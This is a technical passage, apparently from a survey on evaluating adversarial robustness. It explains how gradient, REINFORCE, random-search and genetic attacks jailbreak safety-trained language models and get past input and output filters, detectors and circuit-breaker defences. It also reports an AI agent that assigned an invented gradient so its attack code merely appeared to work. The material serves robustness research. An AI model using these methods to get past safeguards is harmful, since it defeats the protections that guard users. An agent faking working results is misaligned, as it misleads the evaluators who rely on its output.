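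Backpropagation through dozens of runs of a large network normally requires storing every intermediate result, which takes an impractical amount of memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which needs little memory because it recovers the gradient by solving a differential equation. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Evaluations of similar defences used the identity function as a stand-in for the defence when computing gradients.

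In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) backpropagated directly through the defences, using a version with fewer denoising steps where memory ran out. Accuracy under attack fell sharply on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Defence | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with earlier method | Accuracy with direct backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
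| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | Stand-in | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | Stand-in | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | Stand-in | 47.2% | 0.0% |

The identity function, the stand-in that had worked well in 2018, thus made these defences look much stronger than they were. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that it approximates diffusion purifiers poorly because they make substantial changes even to clean images. It is a good approximation to blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged.

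Even direct backpropagation turned out to be easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined implementations that save memory by storing only the image at each step and recomputing the rest on the way back. They found several errors:

- Some attacks averaged over too few random purifications, which left the gradients very noisy.
- Rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
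- Some implementations didn't reuse the same random noise in both directions, which matters for certain variants.
- In defences that use the original image to guide the denoising, the gradient through that guidance was missing.

Kassis and colleagues corrected these errors and attacked DiffPure again, counting an image as misclassified if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. Accuracy was 17.2%, compared with 36.9% under an earlier attack that supposedly used full gradients. The two attacks used different algorithms, so the corrected gradients may not explain the whole difference. But even the crude stand-in had reduced accuracy to 32.8%, lower than the faulty full gradients did.

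The most extreme case was MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. That guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient and reported about 92% accuracy. With the gradient restored, accuracy fell below 5%. Part of that drop came from a stricter measure, which counted an attack as successful if even one of 128 purifications failed. Under a majority vote, accuracy was still only 26% to 28%.

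Some of DiffPure's robustness was real. Against an attack with correct gradients, it kept 39.5% accuracy under a majority vote over ten purifications, more than twice its accuracy when a single failure counted as a successful attack. Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to about 3%, under a vote over 128 copies, with smooth changes spread across many neighbouring pixels. Their attack limited how different the image looked instead of how much each pixel changed, so it broke the defence under a different constraint.

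Researchers disagree about whether such defences need special attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) added extra losses at intermediate denoising steps. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues argued that averaging gradients over all random purifications misdirects the attack, and concentrated on the vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues reran both attacks with corrected gradients against DiffPure under a majority vote. Accuracy was 39.5% under DiffAttack, 38.3% under DiffHammer and 39.5% under a standard attack, so the largest difference was three images out of 256. On GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the standard attack.

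These results suggest that the length of the chain was not the main obstacle, since an ordinary attack works once the gradients are correct. *ADBM* (2024) varied the number of denoising steps. With one denoising method, using fewer steps hardly affected robustness, which is hard to explain if a long chain was hiding the gradient. With another, using fewer steps reduced robustness but also reduced accuracy on clean images.

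### Gradients that exist but don't help

Repairing gradients takes skill and time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could do it, using 51 implementations of published image defences and dividing each attack into four stages. The best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
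| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with repeated steps | 11 |

AI agents have become far more capable since, so these counts are out of date, but the reasons for failure are still instructive. Many were unrelated to mathematics. For example, none of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When the agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was usually a component with no obvious smooth substitute.

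In nine cases the agent produced a gradient that was useless for an attack. In one of them it had wrapped a non-differentiable operation in a block of code and assigned it an invented gradient, the sum of the input's pixels. The software then ran without errors and returned nonzero values, but these were unrelated to how the defence responds to changes. Checking that the gradient isn't zero would miss this problem. It is safer to take some steps along the gradient and see whether the loss on the unmodified defence improves.

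### When black-box search beats a white-box attack

Since white-box access includes black-box access, a black-box search with a similar budget shouldn't find failures that a gradient attack misses. If it does, the gradient attack is broken, and its low success rate is no evidence that the defence is robust.

Thermometer encoding illustrates the diagnostic. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. Yet adversarial images made on a different model, without gradients from the defended one, reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues took this as a sign of obfuscated gradients. Using a suitable stand-in for the encoding, they reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone.

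They list other warning signs: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, random sampling finds failures that a gradient attack misses, allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't always succeed. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to an unlimited change is an attack on free embeddings. If even that fails on an open model, the evaluator should suspect the attack before crediting the defence.

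On text, a gradient attack may lose to black-box search because a module blocks the gradient or because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of replacing tokens, and the diagnostic can't tell these causes apart. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching in text directly, because the space of prompts is vast and discrete. That reason is the first premise, and it would apply even to a single undefended model. The diagnostic also can't rule out a problem when the gradient attack beats black-box search, since the attack may still be far weaker than it could be.

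### What remains when modules exchange text

Some obstacles to gradient attacks on language-model pipelines are only a matter of implementation. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a defence on Falcon-Mamba, a language model whose fast inference code isn't differentiable. A slower version of the same computation is differentiable, so the evaluation ran GCG through that version for the usual 500 steps. The attack succeeded on 22% of 100 harmful requests without the defence and 6% with it.

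An input filter and the main model usually both read the prompt directly rather than forming a chain, so the main model's gradient doesn't pass through the filter. An evaluator with both sets of weights can compute a separate gradient for each, using the filter's logit in place of its verdict. If the two models use different tokenisers, their gradients can't simply be added. The gradients may also point to different changes to the prompt.

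A paraphraser stands between the prompt and the main model. The identity function, the usual stand-in for computing gradients, is an even poorer approximation of a paraphraser than of a diffusion purifier. The paraphraser keeps the prompt's meaning but replaces its tokens, often changing their number and order, so there is no token-by-token correspondence along which to pass a gradient back.

The output filter also comes after generated text. Its verdict on any particular reply has no slope with respect to the prompt, but its average verdict over all possible replies does. If the main model writes reply $Y$ with probability $p(Y \mid x)$, and $s(Y)$ is 1 when the filter passes the reply and 0 when it blocks it, then

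$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}[s(Y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[s(Y)\, \nabla_x \log p(Y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ stands for the prompt's embeddings. The evaluator needs gradients only from the main model, and the filter can be a complete black box. To measure full success, $s(Y)$ can be 1 only when the reply also shows the unwanted behaviour. Robotics researchers use the same identity, known as REINFORCE, for their score-only estimates. Text between modules therefore doesn't make the gradient of the average vanish, though the evaluator has to estimate it from samples.

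Those estimates can be very noisy. If one reply in a thousand succeeds, a batch of 100 replies contains no success about 90% of the time, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias, because an estimate that is correct on average looks consistently wrong in any sample of practical size. The estimate is also still a gradient with respect to embeddings, so it predicts the effect of replacing a token no better than a single model's gradient does.

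GCG allows a less demanding compromise, in which an evaluator takes the gradient for the shortlist from the main model alone and then tests the candidates on the whole pipeline. As with BPDA, the forward pass is exact and the backward pass is approximate. Each test takes longer than in ordinary GCG, which needs only one pass over a fixed target phrase, because the main model has to generate a reply before the output filter can check it.

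An evaluator who can reach a module only through a commercial interface cannot compute its exact gradient, and must choose between a surrogate's gradients and a search guided by scores. If the interface returns only "pass" or "block", and blocks almost every candidate, a genetic algorithm has no more information to use than a gradient estimate built from the same verdicts.

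## Proxy losses and conflicting objectives

Even with exact gradients, an attack can fail because its loss doesn't measure what the attacker wants, or because one prompt has to meet several goals at once. The third premise of the case for black-box search is about conflicting goals, but a badly chosen loss can produce equally low success rates. An evaluator therefore has to tell the two problems apart before blaming either on gradients.

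### When the loss is not the goal

An attacker on a chatbot wants a prompt $x$ that makes harmful replies likely. As a loss, this is

$$L_{\text{goal}}(x) = -\log \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$, and $H$ is the set of all replies that a judge would count as successes. Nobody can compute this sum, because $H$ contains far too many replies. Attackers therefore minimise a proxy loss, a computable quantity that stands in for the goal. GCG and most later attacks use the affirmative-prefix loss:

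$$L_{\text{prefix}}(x) = -\log p(a \mid x)$$

Here $a$ is a fixed opening phrase that agrees to the request. Computing this loss takes one run of the model, and a response that begins by agreeing often goes on to comply.

However, $p(a \mid x)$ is the total probability of every reply that opens with $a$, and many of those replies are harmless. The model may agree and then stop, treat the request as a joke, or give an answer too vague to be useful. Suppose one prompt produces the phrase 90% of the time, and a harmful answer follows in 5% of those cases. Another prompt produces it 30% of the time, and a harmful answer follows in half of those cases. The first prompt has a much lower loss, but it leads to a harmful reply 4.5% of the time, compared with 15% for the second.

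In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four open models from 2023 and 2024 and labelled every reply by hand, counting only complete and realistic answers as successes. About 90% of attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but gave incomplete or unrealistic answers. Attacks that reached a lower loss met fewer refusals but more incomplete or unrealistic answers, so the failure rate stayed above 80%. Even when Zhu and colleagues wrote the opening phrase into the reply themselves, which is equivalent to a loss of zero, the success rate was not significantly higher. Automated judges missed many of these failures. On Gemma-2, some put the success rate at nearly 40% when the true rate was about 10%.

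The model may also be very unlikely to produce the fixed phrase, which makes the loss needlessly hard to lower. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with phrases selected for each model and request, favouring those that the model was likely to produce and tended to follow with a full answer. The table gives GCG's success rates in percent with suffixes of 20 and 40 tokens.

| Model | Standard phrase, 20 tokens | Standard phrase, 40 tokens | Selected phrase, 20 tokens | Selected phrase, 40 tokens |
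|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0 | 26.1 | 24.0 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12.8 | 16.4 | 54.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8 | 16.5 | 45.0 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2 | 9.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |

A longer suffix gives the optimiser more freedom, but on the three newer models it made little difference with the standard phrase. With the selected phrases, it added 8.5 to 15.1 percentage points. The optimiser was the same throughout, so most of the failures with the standard phrase on these models came from the loss, not the gradients. The same judge helped select the phrases and scored the results, which could inflate the gains, but three other judges also showed large improvements.

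### Scoring whole replies

Instead of looking for a better phrase, an attacker can score the replies themselves. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, maximise the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(Y)\right]$$

where a judge model gives each reply a reward $R(Y)$ between 0 and 1. If the reward equals the probability that the reply is harmful, this expectation is the probability that the prompt produces a harmful reply, which is the attacker's real goal.

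The gradient comes from REINFORCE, the identity that also gives a pipeline's average verdict a gradient when text passes between its modules. With $K$ sampled replies, the estimate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[R(Y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(Y_j)\right]\nabla_x \log p(Y_i\mid x)$$

The bracket weights each reply by its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of the other replies. If three replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45. A step along the gradient makes the most harmful reply more likely and the other two less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every weight is zero, so Geisler and colleagues shift the baseline slightly to keep the attack moving away from harmless replies.

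Early in an attack, random samples almost never contain a harmful reply to steer towards. The attack therefore uses up to four replies per step: the standard opening phrase with a continuation, a random reply, the model's most likely reply, and a harmful reply from an earlier step, if one exists. Choosing replies this way biases the estimate but makes the attack much more successful. On Llama 3, adding only the random reply left the success rate at about 35%. Also adding the stored harmful reply raised it to 56%, and adding the most likely reply raised it to 73%.

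Geisler and colleagues tested the new objective on 200 HarmBench requests, using GCG and their own PGD attack for text. Success rates are in percent, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | GCG, prefix loss | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, prefix loss | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
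| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

GCG's rewards and final verdicts came from the same judge, so the search may have exploited that judge's mistakes. But PGD used rewards from a different judge, and it also improved on every model.

The difference was largest against circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. Against a Llama 3 model with this defence, GCG with the prefix loss succeeded on 2% of requests, which would suggest near-perfect robustness. With REINFORCE, it succeeded on 23%, and on 50% when it started from better example replies, although the 50% test covered only requests on which an attack had already worked against the undefended model.

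A well-chosen phrase can achieve some of the same gains. On undefended Llama 3, GCG with phrases selected by Zhu and colleagues' method succeeded on 70% of requests, almost as many as REINFORCE with the standard phrase. Against circuit breakers, GCG with the selected phrases succeeded on only 14%, while REINFORCE with the selected phrases succeeded on 48%.

Because REINFORCE generates and scores replies, its GCG steps took on average 9.4 times as long as ordinary GCG steps, and its PGD steps took 33 times as long as ordinary PGD steps. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of steps therefore favours REINFORCE. Geisler and colleagues also compared them by running time, allowing ordinary GCG up to 5,000 steps, and REINFORCE still did better on Llama 3 for most time budgets.

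The method samples replies and scores them, as a black-box search would, then uses a gradient to shortlist tokens that might make the better replies more likely. Geisler and colleagues tested these parts separately on Llama 3. Random token replacements did worse than gradient-guided ones under either scoring rule. But random replacements with the REINFORCE score beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so the score mattered more than how the candidates were chosen. The random-replacement variant needs no gradients, but it does need the probability that the model assigns to particular replies, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

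### Several goals, one prompt

A perfect measure of harmful replies still covers only part of what a prompt has to achieve in a pipeline, because the prompt must also get past the filters. The usual approach is to give each of the $m$ goals its own loss and minimise a weighted sum:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i L_i(x)$$

The attacker chooses the weights $\lambda_i$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two of the losses, the cosine of the angle between them is

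$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert\,\lVert g_2\rVert}$$

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, a paper on training one network for several tasks, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. When gradients conflict, a small step that lowers one loss as fast as possible raises the other.

Suppose two goals improve fastest along the gradients $g_1 = (1, 0.2)$ and $g_2 = (-0.9, 0.3)$. The cosine between them is about −0.87, so they point in nearly opposite directions. Their sum is $(0.1, 0.5)$, and according to the linear estimate, a step along it improves the first goal by 0.20 and the second by 0.06. A step along $g_1$ alone would improve the first goal by 1.04, and a step along $g_2$ alone would improve the second by 0.90. But each of those steps is about twice as long as the combined step and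 sets the other goal back by 0.84. Taking both steps in turn gives the same net improvements of 0.20 and 0.06, so the cancellation doesn't come from adding the gradients.

To reduce the conflict, Yu and colleagues project each gradient so that it no longer opposes the other. Their method, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone if the cosine is positive. If it is negative, the method replaces $g_1$ with

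$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2$$

and treats $g_2$ in the same way. In the example, the adjusted gradients add up to about $(0.07, 0.94)$, and a step along this sum improves the goals by 0.26 and 0.22. Some of that gain comes from the greater length of the step. For steps of equal length, projection doubles the improvement in the lagging goal but cuts the improvement in the other by about a third.

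Yu and colleagues stress that conflict between gradients is not harmful by itself, since their plain sum is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. They expect conflict to cause problems when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. In a pipeline, a confident filter's gradient can be close to zero, so the filter has almost no effect on the direction of an attack that follows the sum.

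Projection also has limits. Yu and colleagues prove that for two convex losses, PCGrad either minimises the total loss or stalls at a point where the gradients are exact opposites. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad's steps don't follow a clear objective and rely on projecting the gradients in random order. *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes other remedies, including dropping one of two conflicting gradients at random or choosing steps that improve every goal as well as the average.

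### Fooling a classifier and its detector

Attackers on image models faced the same problem when developers began pairing classifiers with detectors of adversarial images. An attack then had to produce the wrong label without triggering the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detectors they studied and found that the choice of loss was critical.

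When the detector is a separate neural network, one attack combines it with the original classifier into a single imaginary classifier that has an extra class, "adversarial". This class gets the highest score whenever the detector flags the image. An ordinary attack that makes the combined classifier choose the target label therefore fools both networks. On handwritten digits, this attack succeeded every time against one such detector, and the average size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

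The same construction failed against another detector, which runs the classifier 30 times with random neurons switched off and flags images on which the runs disagree. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Its score came from the classifier's probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no fixed weight could balance it against the other terms. Carlini and Wagner then dropped the detector's score and instead minimised the average classification loss over several randomly altered copies of the classifier. If all the copies give the same wrong label, there is no disagreement to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector's apparent robustness to the first attack was due to a poor loss, although the detector did make the task harder, raising the average change to 3.68.

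*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) identified a more general fault in weighted sums. Suppose an image fools a module when that module's score falls below zero. An image with scores of −5 and +1 has a lower sum (−4) than one with scores of −0.1 and −0.1 (−0.2), so minimising the sum favours the first image, although only the second fools both modules. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses its limited pixel changes on a goal it has already met. Adjusting the weight may not help, since a weight that works at the start of the search can be wrong near the end.

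They tried two alternatives. Selective gradient descent targets only the classifier until the image has the target label, then only the detector, and switches back if the label is lost. Orthogonal gradient descent alternates in the same way, but first removes from each gradient the component along the other gradient, so that a step towards one goal disturbs the other goal as little as possible. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when no pixel could change by more than 1% of its range and the detector was set to flag 5% of clean images.

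| Detector looks for | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of deliberately planted weaknesses | 2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Unusual internal activations | at most 13 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
| Labels that change under a transformation | at most 9 | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Unusual differences between neighbouring pixels | 3 | not tested | 98.8 |

With a limit about three times as large, every rate was at least 99.6%. Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the last detector with a differentiable approximation, which makes that comparison less direct than the others.

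Orthogonal steps did much worse than selective ones against the detector of unusual activations, possibly because they always remove the component shared by the two gradients, even when the gradients agree and that component would help both goals. PCGrad avoids this by projecting only when the cosine between the gradients is negative. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trained detectors against attacks of this kind to make the detectors themselves harder to fool, instead of relying on the attacker's loss being poor.

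### Conflict within a single model

*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) measured gradient conflict directly in attacks on π0, a model that controls a robot arm. The model starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of movements over ten steps. The attack places a small patch in view of a simulated wrist camera and optimises its pixels to disturb the model's computation at chosen steps. Each step gives a separate gradient for the same pixels.

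Targeting only the first step caused the robot to fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise do. Targeting the first five steps lowered this to 79.7%. Tae and Lee attribute the drop to conflicting gradients, since those of the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35. They tested this by applying PCGrad. In the table, the surviving share is the length of the summed gradient divided by the sum of the separate gradients' lengths, so 1 means that nothing cancels.

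| Steps targeted | Success, plain sum | Success, PCGrad | Surviving share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 92% | 100% | 0.94, 0.99 |
| First 5 | 77% | 100% | 0.88, 0.97 |
| All 10 | 14.9% | 30.9% | 0.45, 0.74 |

Removing the conflicting components fully restored the attack's effectiveness with five steps but only partly with ten, so conflict explains some of the lost effectiveness, but probably not all. Tae and Lee also found that attacking any one of the last four steps alone almost never worked, so an attack on all ten is partly aimed at poor targets, whether or not the gradients conflict.

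The result doesn't carry over directly to prompts. Pixels are continuous, so they can move in exactly the projected direction, but token replacements usually can't. The goals also differ. Disturbing any early step was enough to make the robot fail, so the attacker could avoid the conflict by dropping the other steps, whereas an attacker on a pipeline can't drop a filter that every prompt has to pass.

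For text, GCG's shortlist suggests a simpler way to use separate gradients. Suppose one token replacement has estimated effects of +5 on one goal and −4 on another, while a second has +0.5 on each. Both sum to 1, so a shortlist based on the sum ranks them equally. An evaluator who keeps the two estimates separate can favour the more balanced replacement, provided that both modules use the same tokeniser.

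### Whether the fault lies in the gradients

Conflict between objectives is mostly a property of the problem, although the third premise treats it as a weakness of gradient-based attacks. If no prompt satisfies every module, a genetic algorithm and a gradient attack will both fail. But a failed search of either kind doesn't prove that no such prompt exists.

A negative cosine between two losses' gradients doesn't prove that no input can satisfy both objectives. Suppose the losses are $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$. At $x=0$ their gradients are −2 and +2, so the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. If each module accepts any loss up to 1.5, every $x$ between about −0.22 and 0.22 satisfies both. If each accepts only losses up to 0.5, one requires $x$ to be at least 0.29 and the other requires it to be at most −0.29, so nothing satisfies both. The gradients are the same in both cases because only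 the thresholds differ.

Conflict between goals also slows a search that never computes a gradient. If the search takes small steps in random directions, the share that improves both goals is $(180^\circ-\phi)/360^\circ$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. This is 25% for perpendicular gradients but about 8% in the example with a cosine of −0.87. In that example, the linear estimate is that no step of length 1 can improve both goals by more than about 0.25, however the search finds it.

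Replacing a token is a large change, so it may improve both objectives even where their gradients are exact opposites. Random proposals can find such a replacement, while a shortlist based on the summed gradient may leave it out. This gives black-box search an advantage, but the reason is again the first premise, that gradients predict the effects of large changes poorly.

Some conflicts come from the losses rather than the goals. A filter's verdict depends only on whether its score is above the threshold, but a weighted sum keeps rewarding lower scores after the prompt has passed. Similarly, a prefix loss targets one particular opening, although many other replies would also meet the goal. These losses can therefore conflict even when some prompt meets both goals.

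### Ranking by feasibility first

Black-box search makes it easy to treat goals as constraints instead of adding them up. Let $c_i(x)$ be the amount by which a prompt exceeds filter $i$'s threshold, so that the filter passes the prompt when $c_i(x) \le 0$. The total violation is

$$v(x) = \sum_i \max(0, c_i(x))$$

and a prompt is feasible if this is zero. A genetic algorithm can then rank its candidates by three rules:

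1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.
3. Between two feasible candidates, the one with the higher fitness wins.

In the following example, fitness is the share of the main model's replies that show the unwanted behaviour, and the weighted score is the fitness minus the two filter scores.

| Candidate | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Fitness | Weighted score | Rank by weighted score | Rank by feasibility |
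|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 2 |

The weighted score ranks C first because C passes the filters by a wide margin, but the extra margin doesn't help the attacker. The score also ranks A above B, even though the first filter blocks A. The feasibility rules rank B first and don't require weighting fitness against the filters.

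Gradient attacks can also treat goals as constraints. Selective gradient descent, for example, ignores the detector until the image has the target label. GCG uses gradients to propose candidates but tests them exactly, so it can rank them by the same three rules. The REINFORCE version of GCG already does something similar. Once the model's most likely reply is harmful, it accepts a new candidate only if the most likely reply is still harmful. Black-box search therefore has a narrower advantage than the third premise suggests: it can apply a constraint without a gradient or a differentiable stand-in for the module.

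Always ranking feasible prompts first can also mislead a search. Harmless prompts pass every filter, so they rank above any promising prompt that a filter narrowly blocks. The population may then fill with harmless prompts with near-zero fitness. To avoid this, the search can keep some of the fittest infeasible candidates or treat a minimum fitness as another constraint. The second rule also needs filter scores, or at least a count of how many filters block each prompt.

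## How black-box search works

Attacks on language models follow much the same loop with or without gradients. Nasr and colleagues divide it into four steps: propose candidate prompts, score them by running the target, select the most promising, and update whatever produces the next proposals. GCG follows these steps, using a gradient to make the proposals, and so does a person who tries a prompt, reads the reply and rewords the prompt. A black-box search has to get its proposals from random changes, earlier candidates or another language model, and its scores from whatever the target returns.

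### Random search

Random search keeps a single candidate, changes it at random, and accepts the change if the score improves. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first released in 2024) used this method to optimise a 25-token suffix added to a manually written prompt template. Each iteration replaced a few neighbouring tokens at a random position in the suffix and kept the change if it raised the log-probability of one agreeing word at the start of the reply.

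On Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, the template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%. It reached 100% when the search for each harder request started from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. Half of the successes therefore depended on a good starting point, which is also why functional homotopy was effective.

The method needs a score that registers small improvements. Anthropic's Claude models didn't return log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues couldn't use random search on them.

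### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates instead of one. Suppose the goal is to find the hidden phrase "small boats drift home", using a list of 20 words. The algorithm has no access to the phrase, but a scoring program gives each candidate one point for every word in the right place. The search starts with four of the 160,000 possible four-word phrases.

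| Candidate | Phrase | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| A | small dogs drift slowly | 2 |
| B | old boats sing here | 1 |
| C | tall birds sing home | 1 |
| D | old dogs sleep here | 0 |

One generation then works as follows.

1. **Elitism.** The best candidate, A, goes into the next generation unchanged, so the best score can never fall.
2. **Selection.** The algorithm draws two candidates at random and makes the fitter one a parent. Suppose that several of these tournaments produce two pairs of parents, A with C and A with B.
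3. **Crossover.** The algorithm cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the ends. Cutting A and C after the third word gives "small dogs drift home", which scores 3, and "tall birds sing slowly", which scores 0. Cutting A and B after the first word gives "small boats sing here", which scores 2. The population has room for only three children, so the algorithm drops the other child of A and B.
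4. **Mutation.** The algorithm replaces a random word in some of the children. In one, "birds" becomes "boats", which raises the score from 0 to 1. In another, "small" becomes "grey", which lowers it from 2 to 1.

The new population has scores of 2, 3, 1 and 1. The best score has risen from 2 to 3 and the average from 1 to 1.75, although one of the two mutations did harm.

Larger tournaments favour the best candidates more strongly. In a population of ten, the best candidate wins every tournament it enters, which is 20% of two-candidate tournaments and 30% of three-candidate ones. Stronger selection improves the average faster but fills the population with near-copies sooner.

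Random search would solve this puzzle easily too. If three words are right, a random change to a random word has a 1 in 80 chance of completing the phrase. Even if every word starts out wrong, random search needs only about 167 tries on average, because each correct word earns a point on its own.

Crossover is more useful when words work only in combination. Suppose the program gave a point for each half of the phrase only if both words in that half were correct. If both were wrong, replacing one would not raise the score, so a search that changed one word at a time and accepted only improvements could not fix that half. Crossover could still join a correct first half from one candidate to a correct second half from another.

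No method does well if the program returns only "right" or "wrong". Every phrase but one then gets the same score, so there is no basis for selecting one wrong phrase over another, and guessing without repeats takes about 80,000 tries on average.

### From word swaps to whole prompts

Genetic attacks on text began in 2018, when Alzantot and colleagues attacked film-review classifiers. Two papers brought the approach to chat models in 2023. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) evolved strings of tokens, and *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) evolved readable prompts. Some recent work still uses plain word-level versions, such as *GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026). Other recent work evolves whole prompts, including *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar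 and Desell, 2026). The methods differ mainly in what they alter and where the fitness score comes from.

| Work | What changes | Source of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues, 2018 | Words, swapped for near-synonyms | The classifier's probability for the wrong label |
| Lapid and colleagues, 2023 | Tokens | Similarity between the reply and a target text |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Words and sentences | The model's probability for a target opening |
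| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | The whole planted text | A second model's grade from 1 to 10 |
| Anifer and colleagues, 2026 | Words | Similarity to a target reply minus similarity to a refusal |
| Shelar and Desell, 2026 | Whole prompts | A moderation model's score for the reply |

Each mutation in the 2018 attack replaced a word with a close synonym. The attack discarded synonyms that fitted the context badly, then queried the classifier to find the most damaging of the rest. The greedy baseline used the same operation without a population. It did much worse and changed more of the text, 19% of the words compared with 14.7%. This is evidence that the population helped, though the attack, with a population of 60, may also have used far more queries.

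Lapid and colleagues used only the model's replies. They converted each reply and a target text into embeddings and used their cosine similarity as fitness. They wanted one suffix that worked on many requests, so they scored each suffix on a random sample of 50. Success rates on two models from 2023 were above 90% in every setting, and populations of ten did about as well as populations of thirty. However, they counted a reply as a success if it opened with the target phrase and contained none of five refusal phrases, so the rates are weak evidence that the replies were harmful.

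*AutoDAN* addressed a different weakness, the gibberish that token-level attacks produce. A language model rewrites a human-written prompt in many ways to form the first population. The search then runs on two levels. At the lower level, each word's score is the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed with its score from the previous round, and high-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. At the upper level, the search swaps sentences between prompts, and a language model rewrites some of the results. The two-level version kept lowering the loss after a version that searched only the upper level had stopped improving.

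*AutoDAN* scores candidate prompts with the same affirmative-prefix loss that GCG minimises, so it inherits that loss's weaknesses. An evaluator also needs the target's output probabilities to run it, although people often describe it as a black-box attack.

In both 2026 papers, the search scores finished replies. Anifer and colleagues assign a fitness of −1 when a reply contains a refusal phrase, so refusals give the search no information about how close it came. Shelar and Desell multiply the moderation score by 0.85 when the model refuses, which keeps some differences between refusals. Anifer and colleagues also found that readable suffixes, which a language model had written around random words, worked substantially better than random tokens.

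The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang et al., 2026) points out that studies often change the representation, fitness, feedback and query budget together. The progress since 2018 is therefore poor evidence for evolutionary search itself. Some or all of it could come from better starting prompts, language models that write better variations, or more informative scores.

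### Keeping the candidates different

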